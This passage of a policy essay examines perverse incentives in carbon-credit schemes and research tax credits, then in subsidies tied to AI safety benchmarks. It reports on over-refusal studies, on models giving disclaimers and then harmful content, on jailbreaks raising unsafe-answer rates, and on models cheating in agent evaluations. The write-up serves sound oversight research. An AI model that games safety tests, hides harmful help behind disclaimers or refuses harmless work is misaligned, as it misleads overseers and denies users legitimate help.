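Plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, produce HFC-23 as waste. Under the rules of the time, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, because the gas traps so much more heat than carbon dioxide. Operators can reduce the waste by adjusting the production process, but a plant that did so had less HFC-23 to destroy and earned fewer credits.

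A plant whose waste equals 1% of its refrigerant output can earn 117 credits per tonne of refrigerant, and a plant at 3% can earn 351. At €10 per credit, the extra waste would bring in €2,340. Öko-Institut (2014), a German research institute, put the running cost of destroying such gases at less than €0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, so destroying the extra waste would cost less than €24.

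The CDM's designers had foreseen this danger. They capped the waste rate that could earn credits at the lower of 3% and the plant's lowest annual rate in a past period. They also capped the amount of refrigerant that counted, based on past production.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for new rules, used the plants' own monitoring reports to show how they had responded. Eleven plants kept their waste rates at or just above the cap, although most plants' rates had varied much more before the scheme. One of them made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual credit limit. It then slowed down or closed, and started up again on the first day of the next crediting year.

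The best evidence came from two plants, one in China and one in Mexico, that temporarily could not earn credits because they had used up their allowance. Both produced much less waste during those periods, and one plant's waste rate dropped to 1.1%. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) analysed data from registered projects and reached the same conclusion. It added that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant the plants made.

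Two plants are a small sample, and the scheme had defenders. The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, published a defence of the rules, according to the environmental campaign group EIA (2010). *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) offered a more careful defence. It modelled 12 projects in China and Mexico and estimated that the plants had also made real, uncredited cuts nearly equal to the false credits, so the projects had little net effect on emissions.

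This is possible because the caps were conservative in some ways. If a plant would have expanded without the scheme, its emissions would have grown while its baseline stayed the same. The result depends on the researchers' model of what the plants would have done, which nobody can check directly. Even if the totals balanced, that would not excuse the extra waste, because the scheme paid some operators to run their plants badly.

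Two Russian factories provided a clearer test. They took part in Joint Implementation, the scheme that Kollmuss and colleagues reviewed, and destroyed both HFC-23 and SF6, a gas used in electrical equipment. Two of their three projects originally followed the CDM's caps but dropped them in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010. The amounts of both waste gases jumped to unprecedented levels in the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste gas per tonne of product, not from higher production.

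The third project had never used the caps. Kollmuss and colleagues report that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits across all the periods without caps, or 66% to 79% of the total. At one plant, SF6 waste equalled 16.9% of useful output from 2008 to 2010, up from 2% before the plant could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

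Some of this waste may never have existed. Russia's national inventory recorded 28 to 53 tonnes of SF6 emissions a year before the projects began, yet the projects' operators claimed to have prevented 93 to 199 tonnes a year. They did not respond to questions from *Nature*, which first published the Scientific American article.

The Russian case also let the researchers measure the effect of the caps in an unusual way, by observing what happened after they were removed. Plants had still gamed the CDM with the caps in place, but the gaming was much worse without them.

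### What the repairs achieved

Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that the CDM's board suspended its HFC-23 rules in 2010 and that its technical panel drafted new ones the following year. Campaigners had asked for a fixed benchmark of 1% or less for every plant. Under that benchmark, a plant with 3% waste would earn no more than one with 1%, so it would gain nothing by making extra HFC-23. Nobody knows how well the revised rules would have worked. Probst and colleagues note that most plants never used them, because demand for credits had disappeared and the plants had stopped issuing any.

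The European Union banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market. Excluding a whole type of project is the surest way to stop paying for it, but the plants could then save money by switching off their destruction equipment. Öko-Institut warned of this risk and recommended that governments require destruction or fund it in some other way. Destruction cost less than €0.10 a tonne, so a legal requirement would have cost the plants little.

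Verra and Gold Standard, two organisations that issue credits, responded to criticism of wind power by excluding it in most countries. The newer Global Carbon Council still accepts it, so developers can apply there instead. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body, is trying to set a common standard with its Core Carbon Principles label, which it awards to credits issued under rules it has approved. In August 2024, the Integrity Council refused the label to credits issued under existing renewable energy rules because the rules' additionality tests were not strict enough.

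Another fix is to have researchers choose similar land outside the project and use what happens there as the baseline, instead of the developer's forecast. Neither the developer nor the scheme can inflate this baseline in advance. When researchers applied the method to forests that had already received credits, most of the claimed benefit disappeared. But the two studies of the same 26 deforestation projects disagreed even though both used comparison land, so a developer that could choose its own comparison might find land that makes its project look more effective. Payments would also be harder to predict, which could deter investors.

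Schemes can also deliberately issue fewer credits than a project appears to have earned. CCCEP's *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, describes his proposal as doing this, because plants would receive credits for only part of the HFC-23 they destroyed. According to Probst and colleagues, the newer CDM rules for nitric acid plants probably do this too.

Under-crediting guards against issuing too many credits in total, but it can make self-selection worse. Suppose credits sell for $10 and a scheme issues only half as many for each tonne saved. A project that costs $8 per tonne now earns $5 per tonne and drops out. A wind farm that its developer would have built anyway still profits from every credit, so it stays. The scheme spends less, but a larger share of the money goes to projects that did not need it.

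Forest schemes often hold some credits in a reserve (a "buffer pool") to replace those lost if trees burn or die. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* concludes that the state's pool holds far too few credits for this purpose. A study of 57 other forest projects, cited by Probst and colleagues, found that developers had received 26.5% more credits than they would have if these risks had been properly accounted for. Even a large reserve would not correct an inflated baseline, because if none of a project's credits are real, the ones in the reserve are worthless too.

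In 2021, governments agreed that baselines in the Paris Agreement's new crediting scheme, under Article 6.4, must be below business as usual, which makes under-crediting the general rule. In May 2025, the scheme's supervisory body adopted a detailed standard for setting baselines and lowering them over time. But governments also agreed to carry over an estimated 3 billion tonnes' worth of credits from the older CDM, according to Calel and colleagues. An article on VoxDev, an economics website, warns that Article 6 and the newer Chinese and Indian markets allow trading under rules similar to the CDM's. As of late 2026, no study appears to have measured whether the Article 6.4 rules or the Core Carbon Principles label have made credits more accurate.

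### When an AI company sets its own starting point

A government might pay AI developers for improving on their own earlier models. For example, it could test each new model with 1,000 dangerous requests and pay $100,000 for every harmful answer eliminated since the previous model.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from last year's model | 300 | 60 |
| Harmful answers from this year's model | 50 | 50 |
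| Reward | $25 million | $1 million |

The two firms now sell equally safe models, but Firm A earns 25 times as much because it used to sell a more dangerous one. Firm B might decide to hold back its next safety improvement until after the government has recorded a baseline. It might also release a model with weak safeguards one year and collect the reward for fixing it the next. (Research tax credits that compare a company's spending with its own past can create a similar incentive.)

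Self-selection would add to the cost. If half the developers improved by 50 answers and the other half got worse by 50, the industry as a whole would be no safer. But only the improving firms would apply, and the government would pay each of them $5 million.

Comparing a model with a version of itself without safeguards would avoid the problem of old models, but it would create an incentive like the one at the refrigerant plants. A developer can make a model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data or by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose one developer removes the material, and its model gives 200 harmful answers without safeguards and 20 with them, an improvement of 180. A second developer leaves the material in, and its model goes from 900 to 50, an improvement of 850.

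The first model is safer in both conditions, but the second developer would earn almost five times as much. That developer would also have a reason to put more dangerous material into the training data, just as the chemical plants had a reason to make more waste. Anyone who removed the safeguards would then have a more dangerous model.

Using an industry average as the baseline would solve these problems but bring back the problem seen in California's forests. A model built only for translation might give few harmful answers because it is bad at chemistry. If the baseline were the average for all AI models, the model's developer would earn a large reward without doing any safety work, so the government would need to compare models with similar abilities and uses.

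The most suitable fix is a fixed benchmark, set outside the company and close to the best performance anyone has achieved with a comparable model. If the best existing models gave 40 harmful answers, the government could pay only for results below 40. Firms A and B would both earn nothing at 50 and the same amount at 20. Neither would gain from having sold a worse model in the past or from making the unprotected version more dangerous. The government would have to lower the benchmark as the technology improved, ideally based on the whole industry's results so that no single firm could keep it high.

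Matched comparisons would be less reliable for AI because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they differ in many ways. Under-crediting would save money but still favour firms that had planned to improve anyway. A reserve could hold back part of the reward in case a model later proved unsafe, but it would not correct an inflated baseline.

A benchmark this strict would give the developers with the most dangerous models little incentive to improve, since they might not expect to reach it. A lower benchmark would bring them in, but leading firms would also be paid for safeguards they already had. Requiring cheap, well-understood safeguards by law would avoid this choice, as it would have for HFC-23.

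## Relabelled spending under research tax credits

Most proposals for an AI safety tax credit would pay for research spending, so the government wouldn't have to score AI models or set baselines for them. A tax authority can check payrolls and invoices, but it can't easily tell what the work was for. Companies could exploit this by relabelling, which means reclassifying existing spending so that it qualifies for a benefit.

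Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on a safety team and $400 million on making its models more useful to customers. Congress then passes a 25% tax credit for increases in safety research. The company's tax advisers look for other work that fits the credit's definition and find engineers who train the company's chatbot not to give false or offensive answers. They move 5% of the product budget, $20 million of salaries and computing costs, into the safety category. The company now reports $60 million of safety research and claims an extra $5 million, although nobody there has changed what they do. If the definition covers the engineers' work, the claim may be legal.

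### China's research thresholds

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured relabelling in China's InnoCom programme. Since 2008, companies certified under the programme have paid 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%. To qualify, a large company must spend at least 3% of its sales on research and development, a medium-sized one 4% and a small one 6%. Applicants must also pass an audit and meet conditions on their staff and products.

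A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million would owe 25 million yuan in tax if it spent 29 million on research. By spending one million more, it could cut its tax bill to about 15 million.

Chen and colleagues used tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies in each size group bunched just above their own group's threshold and not at the others. Large foreign-owned companies did not bunch before 2008, when they had other tax breaks, but began bunching at 3% once the government removed them. The researchers estimated the size of the response by fitting a smooth curve to the companies far from each threshold and using it to predict what companies near it would have reported without the programme. In 2011, large companies in the affected range reported 25% more research than predicted, medium-sized ones 17% more and small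 ones 10% more.

Chinese companies must report research as part of their administrative expenses, along with office salaries and business travel, and this rule helped the researchers detect relabelling. A company that reclassifies a manager's salary as research reports more research spending and lower other administrative expenses. At the threshold, large companies' other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The other two groups showed similar drops at their own thresholds. The researchers found no sign that companies were manipulating their sales figures instead.

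The drop could have innocent explanations, such as companies recording research they had previously missed. Chen and colleagues also built a model in which large companies choose between doing more research and relabelling other costs. They estimated that, on average, 24.2% of the research spending participating companies reported was relabelled from other costs. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. But the programme also increased real research by 16.4% at the median participant.

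The 24.2% is a share of all reported research, so relabelling made up a larger share of the increase. A company that matched both figures and would have spent 100 million yuan without the programme would spend 116 million and report about 154 million. Only about 30% of its reported increase would be real, although this estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average. An earlier version of the study, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), attributed 30% of the increase to relabelling, which would make 70% of it real. The evidence suggests that the increases in real spending and relabelling were both large, but it does not support a precise split.

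### When relabelling makes a credit expensive

Chen and colleagues also simulated replacing InnoCom with an American-style credit of 20% on research above a base amount. If the base equals what the company would have spent anyway, the cost to the government of each extra dollar of real research is:

Cost = (1 − *t*) × *τ* × [1 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × *D*/(*D* − *D*₀)]

Here *t* is the corporate tax rate, *τ* is the credit rate and *δ* is the share of reported research that the company has relabelled. *D* is its real research spending, and *D*₀ is what it would have spent without the credit. The first term appears because a company that claims the credit gives up an equal amount of tax deductions.

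With a 25% tax rate and no relabelling, the government pays 15 cents for each extra dollar of research. If a company raises its real spending from $100 million to $110 million but relabels 24% of what it reports, the cost per extra dollar of real research rises to 67 cents. If it raises real spending only to $101 million, the cost is $4.93, because the government is subsidizing about $32 million of relabelled expenses to get $1 million of extra research.

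In the simulation, the ordinary credit was much cheaper than InnoCom when nobody relabelled, but more expensive when companies relabelled 24% of reported research. The two cost the same at about 14%. The researchers argue that relabelling would be easier under an ordinary credit because officials would have to spread their audits over many more companies.

This is somewhat encouraging for AI, since few companies build the most advanced models and the government could audit all of them closely. But the auditors would need to understand the research, and Narotzki's review of the *Racing to Safety* draft warned that tax authorities may lack the expertise.

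### Why the 1981 credit was worth so little

When Congress created the American research credit in 1981, it tried to avoid paying for research that companies were already doing. The credit covered 25% of the amount by which a company's research spending exceeded its average over the previous three years, according to a history in Tax Notes. But any extra spending also raised the company's baseline for the next three years.

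A company that spent an extra $3 million in one year would earn $750,000 more in credit. The extra spending would also raise its three-year average by $1 million in each of the next three years, so if it was still claiming the credit, it would lose $250,000 a year, or the full $750,000. Its only gain would be the use of the money in the meantime, like an interest-free loan. At an interest rate of 10%, that would be worth about $128,000, or 4.3% of the extra spending.

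Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, reported that GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had estimated the credit's average effective rate at about 4% from 1981 to 1983. GAO's *Tax Policy* (1988) examined the tax returns of 927 large corporations and calculated that a flat credit on all their research would have paid them the same total at a rate of 3% in 1981 and 5% in 1982. Congress had made the credit more complicated to reward new research, but may have given companies no stronger an incentive than a flat credit of the same cost.

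In 1989, Congress changed the baseline to:

Base = (research ÷ gross receipts, 1984–1988) × average gross receipts over the previous four years

If a company had spent 5% of its receipts on research in the 1980s and its receipts now averaged $1 billion, its baseline was $50 million, no matter how much it had spent on research the year before. GAO explained in a later report that this removed the penalty for spending more.

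However, a fixed baseline becomes less accurate over time. A company whose industry has become more research-intensive since the 1980s can collect credit for work it would do anyway, while one whose industry has become less so may get nothing for a real increase. GAO suggested in 1995 that officials review the base periodically, but Congress did not require it. Congress later added a simpler option. Congressional Research Service (2016) describes it as a credit of up to 14% on research spending above half the company's average for the past three years. Under this option, the baseline again rises with the company's own spending, but by half as much. At the 14% rate, an extra $3 million of research in one year earns $420,000 in credit and reduces the company's credits over the next three years by a total of $210,000.

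### One extra dollar under the ARI rule

The credit from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also has a moving baseline, because a developer's safety spending must exceed the previous year's. Haykel says this condition will stop the credit from "subsidizing existing investments", but the Matrix example applies the 25% rate to the company's whole $40 million budget. If any increase is enough to qualify, a company could earn the credit on its whole budget by spending one dollar more than it did the year before.

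| Last year's safety spending | This year's | Credit on the whole amount | Credit on the increase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000,000 | $40,000,000 | None | None |
| $39,999,999 | $40,000,000 | $10 million | 25 cents |
| $36,000,000 | $40,000,000 | $10 million | $1 million |
| $20,000,000 | $40,000,000 | $10 million | $5 million |

A developer could start with a $40 million safety budget and add one dollar each year. Over the credit's ten-year life, it would collect about $100 million for a total of $55 in additional spending, and its safety budget would shrink after inflation.

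The rule would also discourage a developer from responding quickly to a new danger. A developer that raised its spending from $40 million to $60 million for one urgent project, then cut it to $45 million, would get no credit in the third year, even though it was still spending more than in the first. It would do better to spread the project over several years.

Paying only for the increase would remove the one-dollar loophole, but using last year's spending as the baseline would bring back the problem of 1981 in a worse form. An extra $3 million would earn $750,000 this year and cost $750,000 next year, so the credit would amount to an interest-free loan lasting only a year. At 10% interest, that loan would be worth 2.3% of the extra spending. A developer could also alternate between spending $20 million and $60 million instead of spending $40 million every year. It would collect $10 million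 every second year without raising its total spending, perhaps just by changing the dates of large computing contracts.

Congress would also have to choose between a true credit and the tax exemption in Haykel's example, which would save the company only $2.1 million, or about 5 cents for each dollar of safety research. That smaller benefit would weaken the incentive for real research, but one extra dollar could still save the company the full $2.1 million.

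### Safety research that also improves the product

Existing law requires companies to prove that their work is research. For each product or process, they must pass a four-part test and keep detailed records, as *A Novel Convolution-Based Stratified Attribute Estimator for QRE Determination* (2026) explains. An AI safety credit would also require officials to decide whether the research was for safety, and much of the work in ARI's eight categories also has a commercial use.

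In human-feedback training, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The raters may prefer answers that refuse to help with a crime, but they also prefer clear, useful answers, and the model learns both preferences from the same process. A developer could reasonably call this alignment research, but it is also part of how companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot that people will pay for.

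Robustness research can stop attackers from manipulating a model, and a bank that wants a reliable customer service chatbot will also pay for robustness. Interpretability may help researchers discover that a model is deceiving its users, and engineers can use the same methods to find out why it makes coding mistakes.

Even honest accountants could disagree about how to divide the cost. If a developer spends $100 million on human-feedback training and 10% of the examples concern dangerous requests, it could claim $10 million, in proportion to the examples. If leaving those examples out would have saved only $2 million, it could claim that amount instead. Or it could claim the full $100 million, on the grounds that the safety examples work only as part of the whole process. A 25% credit would be worth $2.5 million, $500,000 or $25 million, respectively.

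Better bookkeeping would not settle which spending counts as safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls separating computing costs from labour costs "straightforward accounting", but the bill for the chips does not show the purpose of a training run. Officials would reject some of the most valuable safety work if they excluded all research with a commercial use, but they would subsidise a large part of ordinary product development if they accepted all research with a safety use.

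ARI's requirement to publish findings would help a little. Haykel suggests that outsiders could use the publications to assess whether the credit was producing meaningful research. They could at least check that the research existed and judge its quality, except where the company had redacted the findings. But they would not know whether the company had planned to do the research anyway.

### Is relabelling irrational?

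Relabelling does not require the kind of elaborate scheme to divert subsidies that Arbel argued would be irrational. The researchers keep doing the work the company already wanted, and the company also collects the credit. It pays only for its advisers' time and accepts some risk of failing an audit.

In the Chinese study, Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelling cost companies an average of 9.8% of what they saved by not doing the research, and found that the cost rose steeply as companies exaggerated more. This gives Arbel's argument some support, since it suggests that audits can keep relabelling within limits. But relabelling within those limits was still rational, and many companies did it.

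Damage to a company's reputation is also a weaker deterrent than Arbel suggests. American tax returns are confidential, and many researchers would accept a company's description of its human-feedback training as alignment research. Arbel says the longer article with Eyal-Cohen includes attestation and audit mechanisms to separate safety work from capability work. Preventing relabelling would depend mostly on those mechanisms, because relabelling is in a company's interest.

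### Splitting diseases to qualify as rare

The Orphan Drug Act, Arbel's main precedent, shows both responses. It gave drug companies a credit for 50% of the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases. At first, a company had to show that the drug would be unprofitable, which was so difficult and expensive that few applied. In 1984, Congress replaced this direct test of whether a company needed the money with a threshold that officials could check more easily, under which a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans.

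*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) counted clinical trials instead of spending. Trials are better evidence of real research because a company cannot create a new one by changing its accounts. Yin estimated that the law increased new trials per year for long-recognised rare diseases by 68%. For the rarest diseases, the effect was brief and probably came from drugs that companies had already developed and shelved. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) confirmed that the increase lasted only for the more common of the rare diseases.

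Companies also found they could divide a common disease into smaller ones, a practice critics call "salami slicing". If a disease affects 300,000 people, a company can seek approval of a drug for a subtype that affects 100,000 and claim the credit. It can then sell the drug to many of the other patients, because American doctors may prescribe a drug for uses the regulator has not approved.

Some subtypes are medically real, so Yin looked for patterns that medical advances would not explain. Companies seldom split diseases that were already rare. Trials for qualifying subtypes rose more than fivefold among diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients, relative to more common diseases. For the more common diseases, a narrow approval would have cost companies more in lost marketing. Doctors prescribed the drugs for these subtypes more than three times as often as other orphan drugs approved for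 similar numbers of patients.

Yin estimated that 25% of the trials generated by the law came from artificial splitting. At least 10% were pure relabelling, trials that companies would have run without the credit. The other 15% were new, but were for drugs with markets large enough that they should not have needed a subsidy. Yin also estimated that about 60 of the 240 orphan drugs then on the market came from artificial splitting and another 60 treated genuine subtypes.

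The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to stop the practice by requiring a subtype to be "medically plausible", but did not define the term. In 2013, it began requiring companies to show why the drug would be unsuitable for other patients with the disease. Even so, *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe, 2017) found that 13 of the 84 orphan drugs approved from 2009 to 2015 were for genetic or similar subsets of more common diseases, and that nearly all of these later gained other approved or recommended uses. This does not prove that the companies were gaming the law. An FDA official told KFF Health News that finding new uses for existing drugs can benefit science and patients. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug with nine orphan approvals, has been cited as an example of both this and salami slicing.

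Arbel is right that the orphan drug credit redirected research, and a programme in which a quarter of the new trials are wasteful may still be worth having. But an AI credit would probably be more prone to relabelling. The FDA can ask for evidence of how many people have a disease and whether a drug would also help patients outside the group it targets. A tax official deciding whether a training run is safety research has no patient numbers to check, and applying the 2013 rule would mean rejecting most work that also improves a product.

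## Higher safety scores without safer systems

If the government paid for test scores instead of research spending, tax officials would only need to know how the finished AI model behaved, not what a training run was for. But developers can raise a model's score in several ways without making it safer for users, and models sometimes cheat on tests without anyone at the company intending it.

### How a safety benchmark works

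A safety benchmark consists of prompts or tasks, a grader that judges the model's responses, and a rule that turns those judgements into a score. A government that tied money to the score would add a pass mark.

One prominent example is AILuminate, which tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025). It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit whose board represents companies and academia. Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. Developers can practise on one set of 12,000 prompts, while MLCommons keeps another 12,000 secret for the official test. Some prompts ask for harmful help directly, and others add a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up questions. MLCommons now offers the test in English and French.

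Several AI models jointly label each answer safe or unsafe, and people check a small sample. MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses, because a developer could install the same ones as a filter and get a perfect score even if its product were not perfectly safe.

The score is the percentage of unsafe answers. For most grades, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system. In the first version, the reference system was the worse of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. The table shows the grades if the reference system gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts.

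| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% unsafe | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

Several leading models have earned safety grades of "Good" or "Very Good", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but every model tested became less safe when the prompts included jailbreaks. The grade given without jailbreaks mostly describes how a chatbot responds to unskilled users. Ghosh and colleagues mention a preliminary study in which software that kept adjusting its prompts raised the success rate of its attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

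### Training on the test

The simplest way to raise a score is to train the model on the test questions. This contamination can be accidental. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI found and disclosed several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data. After such training, a high score may show only that the model remembers the test, and it may still respond unsafely to the same request in different words.

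Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but reworded copies are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on reworded questions from a benchmark. The models improved on that benchmark, even on questions that had no copy in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Training on questions about similar topics did not help. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded copies could raise scores on the unseen questions about as much as exact copies did.

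This is a problem for any benchmark with a practice set. MLCommons drew AILuminate's practice and official prompts from the same pool. If the finding also holds for safety tests, a developer could train on the practice prompts and raise its official score without seeing an official prompt.

An evaluator can look for contamination by comparing scores on public prompts with scores on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared these scores for ten safety filters, separate models that block harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. All ten did worse on 145 newly written prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best public score, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new prompts. One of IBM's filters fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, so a buyer who relied on the public scores would have rejected it even though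 it did better than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts.

These drops could have causes other than contamination. Many of the new prompts were harder because they disguised a harmful aim as business or research. The public set also included hundreds of harmless conversations, which a lenient filter would correctly let through, while almost all the new prompts were harmful. But Qwen3Guard caught 82% of the harmful prompts in the two sets combined, so leniency does not explain the fall in its score.

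Models may also learn to recognise the typical wording of safety tests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) points out that two popular public test sets are full of incriminating phrases that even unskilled criminals would rarely use. A model that has learned to refuse those phrases gives little protection against criminals who avoid them.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) made a broader comparison between chatbots' existing scores on a fixed collection of safety tests and their responses to new harmful requests. An AI system wrote these requests based on documented AI incidents. The chatbots were also asked harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Newer models have since replaced many of these chatbots, but the results are still informative.

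| Model | Safety score on fixed tests | Safe responses to new harmful prompts | New harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Grok 4 | 97.0% | 68.6% | 99.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% | 83.9% |

Five models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Gemini 3, scored at least 93% on the fixed tests but below 70% on the new prompts. Other models' scores held steady or improved.

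The researchers mainly blame the way the fixed score combined different tests. Seven of its nine tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, and two measured whether its answers contained harmful language. A model that frequently refuses gives the language tests little to measure. The combined score's ranking of models was almost unrelated to their ranking on the new prompts, with a rank correlation of −0.016 (1 would mean an identical order). The average of the seven refusal tests matched the new ranking much better, with a correlation of 0.670.

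Deniz and colleagues also chose difficult prompts on which models disagreed. This helps reveal which models are weaker, but it exaggerates how often they would fail in ordinary use. The same caution applies to *AgenticEval* (2025). It reports significant drops in safety scores over successive rounds of testing, but its software used each model's failures to write harder tests for the next round.

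### Refusing too much

AILuminate counts only unsafe answers, so a chatbot that refused every request could earn an "Excellent". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) notes that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". The score would correctly show that the chatbot gives few dangerous answers, but the chatbot could not help a nurse with a question about overdoses.

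In the comparison by Deniz and colleagues, Claude 3.5 was among the safest models on the new prompts but refused about a third of the harmless questions. Gemini 3 answered all the harmless questions but also many of the harmful ones. The researchers concluded that models often react to features that both kinds of question share. But the trade-off is not absolute, since Claude 4.5 scored above 93% on both.

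A model may also refuse because of a prompt's style. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with openly available weights and found that jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the eight gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak versions than to the plain ones. These models may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused even harmless requests written that way. They may also have misunderstood the prompts, or the graders may have made mistakes.

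Paired tests can detect over-refusal by asking for similar help with a harmless task and a risky one. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differed in how dangerous the target was. They gave the requests to 19 models and measured how well each could tell the most dangerous targets from the harmless ones:

Discrimination = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

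A model that refuses everything or nothing gets a discrimination score of zero. Total refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 had the best discrimination score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, and it was no better at spotting risky requests.

This formula counts every refusal of a high-risk request as correct, but those requests described research that could be legitimate. The researchers therefore added 15 requests that any safe model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, and three refused about 1% of the time.

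### Pleasing the grader

Developers can exploit graders' biases. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 AI models as judges of which answer was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. A developer might therefore get a better score by training its model to apologise more, without making the content of its answers any safer.

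Deniz and colleagues found something similar in Google's Gemma 3 models. The largest model sometimes gave an ethical disclaimer and then supplied all the harmful content. It responded safely to 85.5% of the new prompts, compared with 93.8% for the smallest model, but the gap on the fixed tests was only 1.1 percentage points. There is no sign that Google trained it to do this to improve its score.

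Written grading rules can leave similar gaps. In the first version of AILuminate, graders had to check answers about health, law, money and elections for advice and a disclaimer, but not whether the advice was true. A developer could score well in that category by having its model tell every user to consult a professional, even if the rest of the answer was wrong.

AILuminate's graders also mark many safe answers as unsafe. A developer could learn which harmless phrases cause these errors and have its model avoid them, which would improve the model's grade without making it safer.

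An evaluator can check for this by removing apologies and disclaimers and regrading the answers. It can also compare the grades with those of human judges or a second AI grader. When Deniz and colleagues regraded their safety test with another model, no chatbot moved by more than two places. Combining several AI graders into a jury, as AILuminate does, also helps, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that irrelevant wording still influenced even their best juries.

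### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also run many tests and publish only the favorable results. Deniz and colleagues tested whether chatbots would reveal personal information from confidential documents. GPT-5 never did so when the request looked like a database query, but it did 93.4% of the time when asked to paraphrase a record. Its developer could truthfully advertise a perfect result on the first test, but a hospital that used the model to rewrite patient records would have little protection.

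A company can also get a good result by luck if it runs many tests and reports only the ones its model passes. A model with a 10% chance of passing each of ten unrelated tests has a 65% chance of passing at least one. A government can prevent this selective reporting by naming the tests in advance and requiring companies to report every result.

The best-documented case of selective publication involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. Its ranking reflects users' preferences rather than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed data from 2 million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The total was 43 including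 versions tested on the site's separate leaderboard for models that process images.

The scored version also did not have to match the released product. Meta's high-ranking entry in April 2025 was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one voters had liked.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but they also tested the site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

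The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies. With typical random errors of 10 points, the highest score among 27 equally good versions would be about 20 points too high on average.

The effect could be larger with a pass mark. Suppose a model's true score is 78, the pass mark is 80, and chance typically moves a result one point up or down. A single submission would pass about 2% of the time. If the developer submitted 27 equally safe versions and their results varied independently, at least one would pass about 46% of the time.

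Extra submissions also give the developer more examples of what people ask. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and compared them on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw only limited benefits on other tasks.

### When the model cheats

Models can also raise their own scores, especially in agent evaluations, where they use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to complete multi-step tasks. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's records of past evaluations for cheating, which they defined as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants to measure and how the task works.

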